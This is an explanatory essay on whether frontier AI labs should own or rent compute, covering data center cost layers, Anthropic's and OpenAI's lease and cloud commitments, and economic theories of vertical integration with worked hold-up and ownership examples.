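# Should AI companies own their data centers or rent them, and who controls frontier models as a result?

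## What does it mean to own or to rent computing power?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. A lab needs computing power, or compute, both to train a model and to run it each time somebody uses the finished product. Training means running calculations over very large amounts of data for weeks or months. The industry measures compute in chips, dollars or gigawatts of electricity. Most of the calculation happens on accelerators, which are chips suited to AI work, such as Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Labs run tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers, the largest of which cost tens of billions of dollars each.

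Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, formerly xAI) mostly own the machines they use to build their frontier models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, mostly rent theirs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026).

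The firms that rent out compute fall into two groups. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google and, by some counts, Oracle and Meta. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Some firms use their own data centers and also rent out capacity in them. In May 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site while renting other capacity there to Anthropic, according to a passage of the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

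"Own" and "rent" are loose words here, because a data center is a stack of assets and services that often belong to different companies.

### The layers of a data center

Land and electricity are the most basic layer of computing power. A site that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs a plot larger than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Land with a large grid connection, permits and an equipment supply already in place is scarce, though land alone is easy to find, and some developers now plan to burn natural gas on the site instead of waiting for the grid.

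The building stands on the land, with its transformers, backup power and cooling. Accelerators give off so much heat that liquid has to carry it away. A coolant runs through the racks and passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which then releases it outdoors, as Epoch AI describes. Developers sell the building and its equipment at different stages of completion. Some stop at a "powered shell", a building with electricity but without the tenant's fit-out. The law firm Miller Thomson explains that this lets them delay much of their spending until a tenant commits. Others deliver a turnkey facility, ready for machines. The physical and electrical plant typically makes up 30% to 50% of a data center's total capital cost, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

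The accelerators and the network that connects them take most of the rest. They arrive in racks. One rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors and is rated at 220 kilowatts.

The layer above the hardware is day-to-day operation, which includes replacing failed parts, monitoring the cooling, and guarding the building. The top layer is cloud software, which assigns machines to customers, stores data, and detects and works around failures, though a lab may add its own software above that. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has spent years on a program that decides which work runs on which chips at which supplier. The program reduces Anthropic's dependence on any one supplier.

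A company can own or rent each of these layers separately. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a site named Lake Mariner, where project companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the finished space and supplies it to Anthropic along with operating services. The Google TPUs for this and four other sites belong to another company, which exists only to buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic. Hyperscalers can rent too. In Ward County, Texas, Nscale has a ten-and-a-half-year lease on a site owned by Ionic Digital. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia GPUs there and sell the compute to Microsoft, according to measuredai's *Neoclouds*.

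### What one gigawatt costs and how long it lasts

Estimates of a data center's cost per gigawatt depend on whether they count only the power that reaches the servers or all the power the site draws, including for cooling. Total power is typically about 1.3 times server power. In November 2025, Epoch AI put the usual cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion went to computing hardware, and at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

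Newer chips have made data centers more expensive to build. According to 卜's Chinese-language news report *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a one-gigawatt site full of Vera Rubin racks would cost $47.3 billion. About 3,560 racks at $9.1 million each made up $32.3 billion of that, and land, building and plant the other $15 billion. Four months later, Bernstein revised its assumptions about memory and storage and cut its estimate to $7.52 million per rack. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) gives Bernstein's new range for the whole site as $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the accelerator, with Nvidia's racks at the top and OpenAI's own chip towards the bottom. That same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the figure at about $50 billion, including the site, power supply and storage equipment, according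 to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026). A fair rough range for late 2026 is therefore $35 billion to $50 billion, though a change in memory prices can move it by several billion.

Companies write off servers and network equipment over four to six years, much faster than buildings and electrical plant, so the annual cost of a data center depends heavily on how long its chips are assumed to last. Epoch AI estimated that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's earlier GB200 racks costs $8.5 billion a year, including both purchase and running costs. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity matters much less. Bernstein put it at about $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt, even at a rather high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

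Contracts also run longer for buildings and power than for chips. Anthropic leases its TPU racks for five years. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. According to Global Data Center Hub, some of Anthropic's agreements for dedicated power and data centers have initial terms of 20 years, long enough to need four sets of five-year chips.

Lead times differ as well. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, while Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it is available. Anthropic therefore says its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". A lab that controls the building first can wait to see which chips are best.

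### From hourly rental to full ownership

The simplest arrangement is to pay a cloud provider by the hour and stop at will. The provider has bought everything and bears the loss if customers leave. The customer chooses from the chips the provider offers. This suits a small company or a short experiment, but a frontier lab may need a hundred thousand chips in one place for months and can hardly count on finding that many available on demand. Short rentals also cost more. *Adding It Up* (Collins, 2026) found that Huang's figure of $40 billion a year in rent for one gigawatt matches the price on deals of three to six months, while contracts of five years or more are priced at between a quarter and just under half of that.

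Labs therefore reserve cloud capacity for years ahead. The provider still finances, owns and runs the machines, but it builds with a particular customer in mind, and a large customer can negotiate over the type of chip. Most of the risk of weak demand passes to the lab for as long as the contract binds it, which can be much shorter than the stated term. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX runs through May 2029, but either company may end it on 90 days' notice.

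In a direct lease the lab rents the building, the chips or both, and decides what runs there, while other companies own the assets and usually operate the site. Buildings are commonly leased on a "build-to-suit" basis. According to the data center operator Flexential, the developer buys the land, builds to the tenant's design and keeps ownership. The tenant signs a long triple-net lease and pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Long-term investors like such leases. In August 2026 Macquarie (2026) announced a venture with GIC, the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves, to develop sites for Anthropic. The two investors will own the venture and provide most of the equity for each project, and Anthropic will be the main tenant.

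A lab that leases a data center can specify the layout, the cooling and the accelerators, and it uses the machines without going through a cloud provider. Unlike a cloud customer, it owes rent on the building even if it cannot fill the space. If the chips are nearly worthless after five years, the loss falls on their owner rather than the lab.

A full owner carries that risk too. It pays for everything up front, though seldom from cash alone. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to a June analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In return, the owner decides everything not already settled by contract. It can keep old chips running for as long as they earn more than their electricity costs, replace them early, or rent spare ones to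 a competitor.

| Arrangement | Who pays up front | Who bears the loss if demand falls | Who chooses the chips | Who has physical and administrator access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Provider; the customer picks from its list | Provider; the customer administers only the machines it rents |
| Reserved cloud capacity | Cloud provider, often with borrowed money | Lab, up to the contract minimum; provider afterwards | Provider, often after negotiation with the lab | Provider; the lab administers its own share |
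| Direct lease | Developers, lenders and chip lessors | Lab until the lease ends; owners afterwards | Usually the lab | Site operator has physical access; the lab usually has administrator access |
| Full ownership | Lab, from cash or loans | Lab | Lab | Lab and the contractors it admits |

The last column concerns security more than money. Physical access means being able to touch the machines. Administrator access means control of the software that manages them. On a cloud provider's machines, this includes software that runs underneath the customer's own. Both kinds of access matter because a trained model is a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The entries describe the usual case, but individual contracts vary.

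### Take-or-pay and credit guarantees

A company that spends $40 billion on a site for one tenant needs some assurance of being paid, usually a take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If a lab reserves $10 billion of compute a year and uses only 60% of it, it still pays $10 billion, so each unit it uses costs two-thirds more. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accepted such minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, for at least $276.2 billion in all. Anthropic owes the money only as the clouds deliver the capacity. Some of its power contracts go further and pass on the cost of fuel with no cap.

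The lab cannot pass this risk on as easily, because its own customers have made no matching commitment. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, but the lab must still pay for the compute.

Suppliers borrow against these take-or-pay contracts. CoreWeave buys accelerators with loans raised against signed contracts, and the average length of those contracts grew from four years to five during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. But if a lab runs out of money, the supplier and its lenders bear the loss that the contract had shifted to the lab. Lenders worry about this with young labs whose revenue is growing fast but that have no long record of profit.

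A credit guarantee covers that remaining risk. A richer company promises to pay some or all of what the lenders would otherwise lose, and it normally puts in no money unless the tenant defaults. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic's TPU racks, guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion of debt that finances them. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest, and the debt without a guarantee carries 8.5%. As Epoch AI notes, this gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

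Guarantors usually have a financial interest in the deals they back. Broadcom earns money when labs install more TPUs. Google, which designs the chips, backs Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return. Labs also give guarantees. Anthropic has promised up to $500 million to back the power contract of an American company that houses its machines. Some guarantees also determine who takes control if a customer stops paying. If Anthropic stopped paying for its TPU racks, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange the sale of the racks. If Fluidstack stopped paying at Lake Mariner, Google could step in as the tenant.

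## What have the leading AI companies bought, leased and built?

Anthropic has published far more about its compute contracts than OpenAI has, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company must file a prospectus describing its business, debts and major contracts before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and revised it several times. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated November 17, two days before trading began. The evidence on OpenAI is mostly announcements and press reports, so it is harder to tell which of its deals are binding.

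Much of the capacity that the two labs have signed for does not exist yet, so their contracts are a better guide to what they will run in 2028 or 2030 than to what they run now.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has made both purchase commitments and leases. A purchase commitment requires it to buy a service such as cloud capacity and pay at least a fixed amount. A lease lets it use a particular building or set of chips for a set time. Under American accounting rules, a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the owner hands over the asset, so companies list leases on unfinished data centers separately.

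By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $265.6 billion of purchases, nearly five times the $54.6 billion of six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. These commitments run for between one and 20 years. Over the same period, its signed leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50.2 billion to about $321.4 billion. Those leases start between 2026 and 2028. After June 30, new and amended agreements added about $245 billion in minimum payments. Anthropic's capital spending for the half-year was only $482 million.

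In its November amendments, Anthropic gave a single total for purchase commitments and leases, which rose from $895.4 billion on November 2 to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of the money is for compute and the infrastructure around it. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Payments through the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, an average of about $106 billion a year, and almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, a pace of about $39 billion a year.

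Minimum payments to three cloud companies make up just under a third of the total. Sean took the figures below from the November 2 amendment and calculated the yearly averages.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
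| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | After a breach by Microsoft, or block by block for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

All three are take-or-pay contracts, so Anthropic must pay for the planned capacity even if it uses less (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The right to drop undelivered blocks could matter, because Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from other companies and told investors in late October that part of it was arriving later than planned. It is unclear whether any of the late capacity was meant for Anthropic.

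About $213.8 billion of the November 2 figure is less firm. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), it belongs to arrangements that include termination rights or depend on conditions still to be met. Some of these contracts take effect only if a partner obtains financing, facilities or approvals, as the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors explains in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this money by September 30, 2027, so almost all the uncertainty is in later years. If a developer fails to raise its loans, Anthropic will owe less but also have less compute.

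The total also excludes contracts without a fixed dollar amount, which Anthropic estimates could cost it another $150 billion to $175 billion as suppliers deliver the capacity. Most of this is probably the extra TPU compute that it has agreed to take between 2028 and 2031, which it valued at $125 billion to $150 billion in the October filing. The final cost will depend on prices, how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it.

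Compute is still short in 2026 despite these deals and construction projects. Anthropic says in the prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute and that it has underestimated its needs before. Short-term commitments accounted for $5.0 billion of its compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter, about half the total. Anthropic says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It cites this as one of two main reasons for its operating loss that quarter. SpaceX supplies some of the compute Anthropic lacks, under agreements that either side can end on short notice from 2027.

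### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan to lease chips itself and house them in dedicated sites that other companies run for it. According to Forlini, Anthropic describes the plan as a growing share of its compute investment, with "long-term economic advantages". It also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. The first such data center opened in 2026.

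A partner secures the land and power for Anthropic and puts up the building. Anthropic leases the site early, sometimes before construction starts, and the partner borrows against the lease. Global Data Center Hub compares this to a store chain that signs a 20-year lease before the mall exists, so that the developer can use the lease to get a bank loan. Anthropic picks and leases the chips later. It already runs its models on four families of accelerator, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can choose among them when the building is ready. Its partners then manage the data center, while Anthropic decides what the machines compute.

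Anthropic does not own these data centers, although Forlini describes the arrangement as "essentially standing up its own data centers". In the venture with Macquarie and GIC, for example, it only pays rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). The chips belong to other companies too. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion before interest over a five-year lease.

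Ownership would give Anthropic rights that the lease does not. During the lease, the owner can sell the site or borrow against it. The owner also decides anything the lease does not cover, such as whether to add a second building on spare land. When the lease ends, the owner gets the building back and can offer it to one of Anthropic's competitors at market rent.

Under Anthropic Direct, though, Anthropic bears costs closer to an owner's than to an ordinary cloud customer's, without getting a data center it could sell. It pays rent on empty space and pays for natural gas at some sites. It has also promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, including the cost of new grid equipment.

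Anthropic expects more of its future investment in compute to be capital spending and lease obligations, so it may eventually own some equipment outright. But it could not buy much of the computing capacity it has signed for. The Associated Press put the size of its November share sale at about $81 billion, which would pay for roughly two gigawatts at $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

### Why the published totals disagree

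Journalists have published different totals for Anthropic's commitments, each covering a different set of contracts. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives one in its headline. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts the data center leases alone at $530 billion. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion comes from the October prospectus.

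| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | Compute deals signed over 11 months | The Information |
| $530 billion | Data center leasing deals | The Information |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus the estimate for TPU compute in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30, as filed on November 2 | EconoTimes |
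| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, as filed on November 10 | EconoTimes |

Adding any of these totals together would count some contracts more than once. Many of the leases in the $530 billion are presumably also among the $517 billion of deals, and the $900.9 billion should include most of both. In the October prospectus, purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started seem to add up to $587 billion as of June 30, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus uses overlapping measures.

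Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile with the prospectus. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed a $417 billion compute deal on December 31, 2025, but on that day Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled at most $105 billion, even if none of them overlapped. The $417 billion probably describes commitments Anthropic made later. A press report from before the October filing put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years. In the filing, Anthropic gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years, which it raised to $121.3 billion a week later. Zinner could not establish whether the press report and the filing refer to the same agreements.

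The November 10 figure of $900.9 billion is therefore the best single number for what Anthropic has signed. Anthropic could pay less, because the figure includes contracts that may end early or never begin, or more, because it leaves out the contracts without a fixed price.

### OpenAI from Stargate to the Ohio lease

OpenAI began with a more ambitious plan. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a new company that would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. The initial investors were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Until then OpenAI had relied on Microsoft, its exclusive cloud provider, and Stargate offered it a chance to own part of its computing supply.

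Companies other than OpenAI owned much of what carried the Stargate name. At the flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings and Oracle supplied OpenAI with computing. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI also announced ordinary cloud contracts for more than $300 billion of compute from Oracle over about five years, $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. Those were the amounts at signing, and OpenAI has since changed some of its arrangements.

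OpenAI moved further towards renting in 2026. It stopped relying mainly on Stargate and made more use of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*. The same article reports that OpenAI's planned compute spending through 2030 fell from about $1.4 trillion to roughly $600 billion in February 2026, then rose to about $750 billion.

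These figures deserve less weight than Anthropic's because they are plans, which OpenAI can revise without breaking a contract, and because Compute Forecast is a small trade site. Part of the drop from $1.4 trillion may also come only from counting fewer years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described that sum in November 2025 as commitments over about eight years, which would run past 2030.

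OpenAI took its clearest step towards leasing on August 17, 2026, when it announced a 20-year lease on a data center campus at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops data centers and power plants, is leading construction and will own and operate the campus, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. OpenAI says at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure will support the campus. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines.

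OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts of the campus's computing capacity to open in 2028 and construction to run through 2032. It has not disclosed the cost of the campus, but at $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, ten gigawatts would cost $350 billion to $500 billion, about as much as the whole Stargate plan of 2025.

As part of the deal, Nvidia is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy and backing the first 4.25 gigawatts of data center capacity. Other terms are known only from press reports. According to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by Deutscher, Nvidia could extend its credit support to the entire campus, and it has agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gives up the lease and no other tenant appears. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up any shortfall in its value, up to $105 billion. That cap is almost three times the planned spending on the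 power plant and transmission lines, so if the report is right, Nvidia must be insuring the data centers as well.

In return, Nvidia gets a long-term site for its products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI can upgrade the site "with each new generation" of hardware. The *Journal* expects the campus to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The lease will outlast any one set of chips, so Nvidia could sell chips for the same site several times.

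OpenAI's head of data centers, Chris Malone, left around the same time. Malone had joined from Meta in March 2025, after more than a decade at Google, and had a senior role in OpenAI's infrastructure decisions while the strategy changed. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the departure to Compute Forecast, which published the news nine days after the Ohio announcement. OpenAI gave no reason and had not yet named a successor. The departure is consistent with a move away from building, but also with an ordinary change of job.

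OpenAI still controlled more than half a dozen sites under construction in August 2026, including Abilene and a newer one in Wisconsin with Oracle, according to Compute Forecast. Control here means that OpenAI has a say in what others build and finance, and its Ohio lease puts it in a similar position. The reported turn from building to leasing is therefore a smaller change than it sounds. OpenAI gave up the idea of getting most of its computing capacity from a venture it partly owned, but it kept its role as main tenant.

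### What Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own

Google comes closest among the frontier developers to owning all of its computing infrastructure. It designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and trains its Gemini models in its own data centers. Its parent, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, mostly for servers and data centers. That spending also supports Google's search engine, YouTube and cloud customers such as Anthropic, so only part of it is for Gemini. Because Google owns the machines, it can move them between its own models and its customers' work, within the limits of its contracts.

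Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025, with no large cloud business to help cover the cost. The capacity it owns mainly runs its social networks, advertising and AI models. But in October 2025 it put Hyperion, a very large data center campus in Louisiana, into a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20% owned by Meta. Meta leases the campus back for an initial four years, with options to extend. If it leaves early, it may have to compensate the owners for a fall in the site's value, up to a limit.

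SpaceXAI built its first large site, Colossus, in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and then built the larger Colossus II. It owns the Nvidia GPUs that it rents to Anthropic, according to Forlini. Before its share sale, SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its customers. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* quotes SpaceX calling this a "dual monetization strategy". SpaceX expected to sign more contracts to rent out capacity.

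### Long leases as the meeting point

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards the same arrangement from different starting points. Anthropic relied on cloud companies and is now leasing whole sites. OpenAI planned to supply itself through a venture it partly owned, but in Ohio it has signed a lease on a site that SB Energy will own. In both cases, an outside company owns a campus built for one lab's needs, the lab commits to it for ten or twenty years, and a chip supplier guarantees some of the debt or rent.

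Both labs still use cloud providers, however. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, and OpenAI has expanded its use of outside cloud providers while signing its own leases.

Meta came to the same arrangement as an owner, but on easier terms. It can leave Hyperion after four years if it pays any compensation due, while OpenAI's lease in Ohio runs for twenty years. According to the *Journal*, SB Energy wanted Nvidia's promise in case OpenAI leaves.

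## When does economic theory say a firm should own its supplier?

SB Energy is building a campus around one tenant, and once SB Energy has spent the money, that tenant can leave or press for better terms. Economists usually study this problem as a question of vertical integration, where one firm owns two successive stages of production, as when an AI company owns the data centers where it trains its models. Most of the theories start from the observation that it would hardly matter which firm owned the machines if the two could write a contract that covered every possible event and enforce it for free.

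### The cost of using markets

In the textbook picture of a market economy, prices move resources to where people want them without anyone giving orders, yet managers direct the work inside companies. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that companies exist because using the market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and renegotiate when circumstances change. When this costs more than directing employees, a firm does the work itself.

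Coase's argument is hard to test in such a general form. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, quotes the economist Stanley Fischer's suspicion that "almost anything can be rationalized by invoking suitably specified transaction costs". A lab that rents and a lab that owns could both be minimizing their costs, so an observer could not predict from Coase's argument alone whether a lab would rent or own.

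### Specific assets and incomplete contracts

Williamson (1971), in *The Vertical Integration of Production*, started from the presumption that a firm should generally buy from the market when prices are competitive and deals are easy to make. Buying is harder when a product is complicated and the two sides have to keep redesigning it, as with a data center for AI chips. A single long contract would have to settle in advance who pays for new cooling, who bears the cost of a delay, and what happens if the next generation of racks draws twice the power. Nobody can list every such possibility, and each gap gives the two sides something to bargain over. The buyer may even save up its requests and present them in complicated bundles to hide how much each one is worth.

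Short contracts make it easier to adjust, but they don't assure the supplier of recovering the cost of special, long-lived equipment. The supplier that wins the first contract also learns the job and may hold the best site, so it faces less competition at renewal. If one firm owns both stages of production, a manager can settle most disagreements with an instruction, which is usually quicker than haggling or a lawsuit. Williamson thought that arguments for integration based on "supply reliability" are mostly about gaps in contracts.

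Uncertain costs are a related difficulty. A supplier that accepts a fixed price will charge extra for the risk of overruns. If the buyer agrees to cover whatever the work costs, the supplier has little reason to keep costs down and may put its best people on other jobs. Anthropic's power contracts that pass on fuel costs without a cap have some of this weakness.

By 1979 Williamson had reduced the theory to three features of a transaction: how uncertain the future is, how often the parties deal with each other, and how specific their investments are. Asset specificity is the value an investment loses if its owner moves it to another use or another trading partner. An office chair loses almost none of its value, but a plant next to one customer's factory or a team's knowledge of one customer's systems may lose most of it.

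Specificity is the most important of these features. If the assets are ordinary, the buyer can change suppliers even when the future is uncertain. If they are specific, uncertainty widens the gaps in the contract, and frequent dealing makes it worth paying for a special arrangement to fill them. Williamson expected a firm to own its supplier when the two deal repeatedly and the assets are highly specialized. For partly specialized assets, he expected long-term contracts between independent firms, because an outside supplier can work at a larger scale and pool demand from customers whose busy periods differ. He kept the same approach in *The Governance of Contractual Relations*, a chapter of his 1985 book.

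He also described what makes the long-term contracts work. Changes in quantity cause few quarrels, because with specialized goods neither side gains much by lying about them. A change in price moves money from one side to the other, so firms tend to allow it only when an outside event, such as a rise in the price of copper, has a known effect on costs.

Williamson expected the benefits of integration to shrink as an industry matures and becomes more predictable. By that reasoning, labs should gain more from owning compute now than later.

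### Hold-up in numbers

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, worked out how much one side can take from the other. They used a printing press as their example, but the same arithmetic works for a data center. Suppose a host spends 100 on a hall built for one lab, which agrees to pay 110 in rent over the life of the lease. The next-best tenant would pay only 70 because it would have to replace the cooling. Assume running costs are zero and all amounts are in today's money.

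Before construction, the host can turn down any rent below the 100 it would spend on building. Afterwards that money is gone whatever the host does, so it is better off accepting any rent above the 70 it would earn from the next-best use. If the lab then says business is poor and offers 75, the host loses 25 by accepting and 30 by refusing. Using the other side's sunk investment to extract better terms is called hold-up. The amount at risk is the quasi-rent, the part of an investment's return above what it would earn in its next-best use. Here it is 110 minus 70, or 40.

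Because the host can foresee this, it may never build the hall. Its expected profit is 10, so it loses money if it has to give back more than a quarter of the exposed 40. It might instead build a more ordinary hall that would suit several tenants but serve this lab less well, or ask for a guarantee like the one SB Energy reportedly got from Nvidia.

The lab is also exposed. Suppose it spent 15 tuning its code to the host's chips, and moving to different chips would mean spending 15 again, plus a delay to its next model that would cost 10. Even if a competing host offers an equally good hall for 110, the current host can charge almost 135 without losing the lab. Once both sides have invested, any rent between 70 and 135 leaves both better off than ending the deal, although they agreed on 110.

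Either side can exploit the other without openly breaking the contract. Klein and colleagues imagined a press owner who raises the price by claiming breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs, which a customer would find hard to disprove. Even an enforceable contract gives limited protection to a customer that cannot wait for a court to rule. They used this to explain why newspaper publishers generally owned their presses and book publishers did not. A newspaper has to come out on time, while a book publisher plans ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country. A lab serving millions of users depends on timely supply, as a newspaper does. A training run planned a year ahead is more like a book, except that few data centers are large enough for it.

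Klein and colleagues predicted that integration becomes more likely as quasi-rents grow. They reasoned that a larger sum at stake makes contracts more expensive to write and enforce but does not make a company harder to run.

### Why ownership also has a cost

If owning a supplier prevents hold-up, it is not obvious why one firm does not own everything. In *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, Hart complains that Williamson explains neither how integration reduces opportunism nor exactly what it costs. Grossman and Hart (1986) go further in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, arguing that firm A could buy firm B, keep B's former owner on as manager, pay B the old contract price and let the manager keep B's profit. The merged firm could then do everything the separate firms did, and A could also give orders whenever that worked better than bargaining.

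Grossman and Hart's answer depends on residual control rights, the owner's rights to decide everything about an asset that contracts and the law leave open. If a contract between a publisher and a printer does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. In another of their examples, a power station burns coal from the mine next door, and the coal turns out to contain more ash than the boiler can handle. If the station owns the mine, it can have the miners dig elsewhere, whereas if the mine owns the station, it can have the boiler modified.

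When A buys B, B's manager loses those rights. A may promise to interfere only when that helps, but no contract can list the decisions this promise covers. B's manager therefore expects a smaller share of the gain from any improvement and makes fewer improvements. In the model, the two sides always renegotiate to the best decision once they know the facts, so the only loss comes from investing the wrong amount beforehand.

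Suppose a lab invests *i*, perhaps in fitting its software to a host's site, and the host invests *h*, perhaps in better cooling and faster repairs. No contract can specify either investment. The investments create a value of 10*i* + 8*h* and cost *i*²/2 and *h*²/2, respectively. Value after costs is highest, at 82, when *i* = 10 and *h* = 8.

In practice, the two sides invest first and then bargain. Each gets what it could earn without the other, plus half of the gain from agreeing. The lab's return on an extra unit of *i* is therefore the average of 10 and what that unit would earn if talks failed. Suppose that under renting this fallback return is 4 for both sides, because the lab could use some of its work elsewhere and the host could find another tenant. The lab's return is then 7 and the host's is 6. The last unit of *i* costs *i*, so the lab invests 7, and the host likewise invests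 6.

If the lab owns the site, it keeps the machines when talks fail, and its fallback return rises to 8. The host's manager has no site to offer anyone else, so the host's fallback return is 0. The lab now invests 9 and the host invests 4.

| Value of each unit the lab invests | Arrangement | Lab invests | Host invests | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best plan | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 10 | Renting | 7 | 6 | 75.5 |
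| 10 | Lab owns | 9 | 4 | 73.5 |
| 14 | Best plan | 14 | 8 | 130 |
| 14 | Renting | 9 | 6 | 115.5 |
| 14 | Lab owns | 13 | 4 | 121.5 |

Renting is better in the upper half of the table, because ownership would lose more value from the host's reduced effort than it would gain from the lab's extra effort. In the lower half, each unit that the lab invests is worth 14, its fallback return under ownership is 12, and ownership is better by 6. If that fallback return stays 2 below the value of a unit, ownership becomes better once a unit is worth more than about 11.2.

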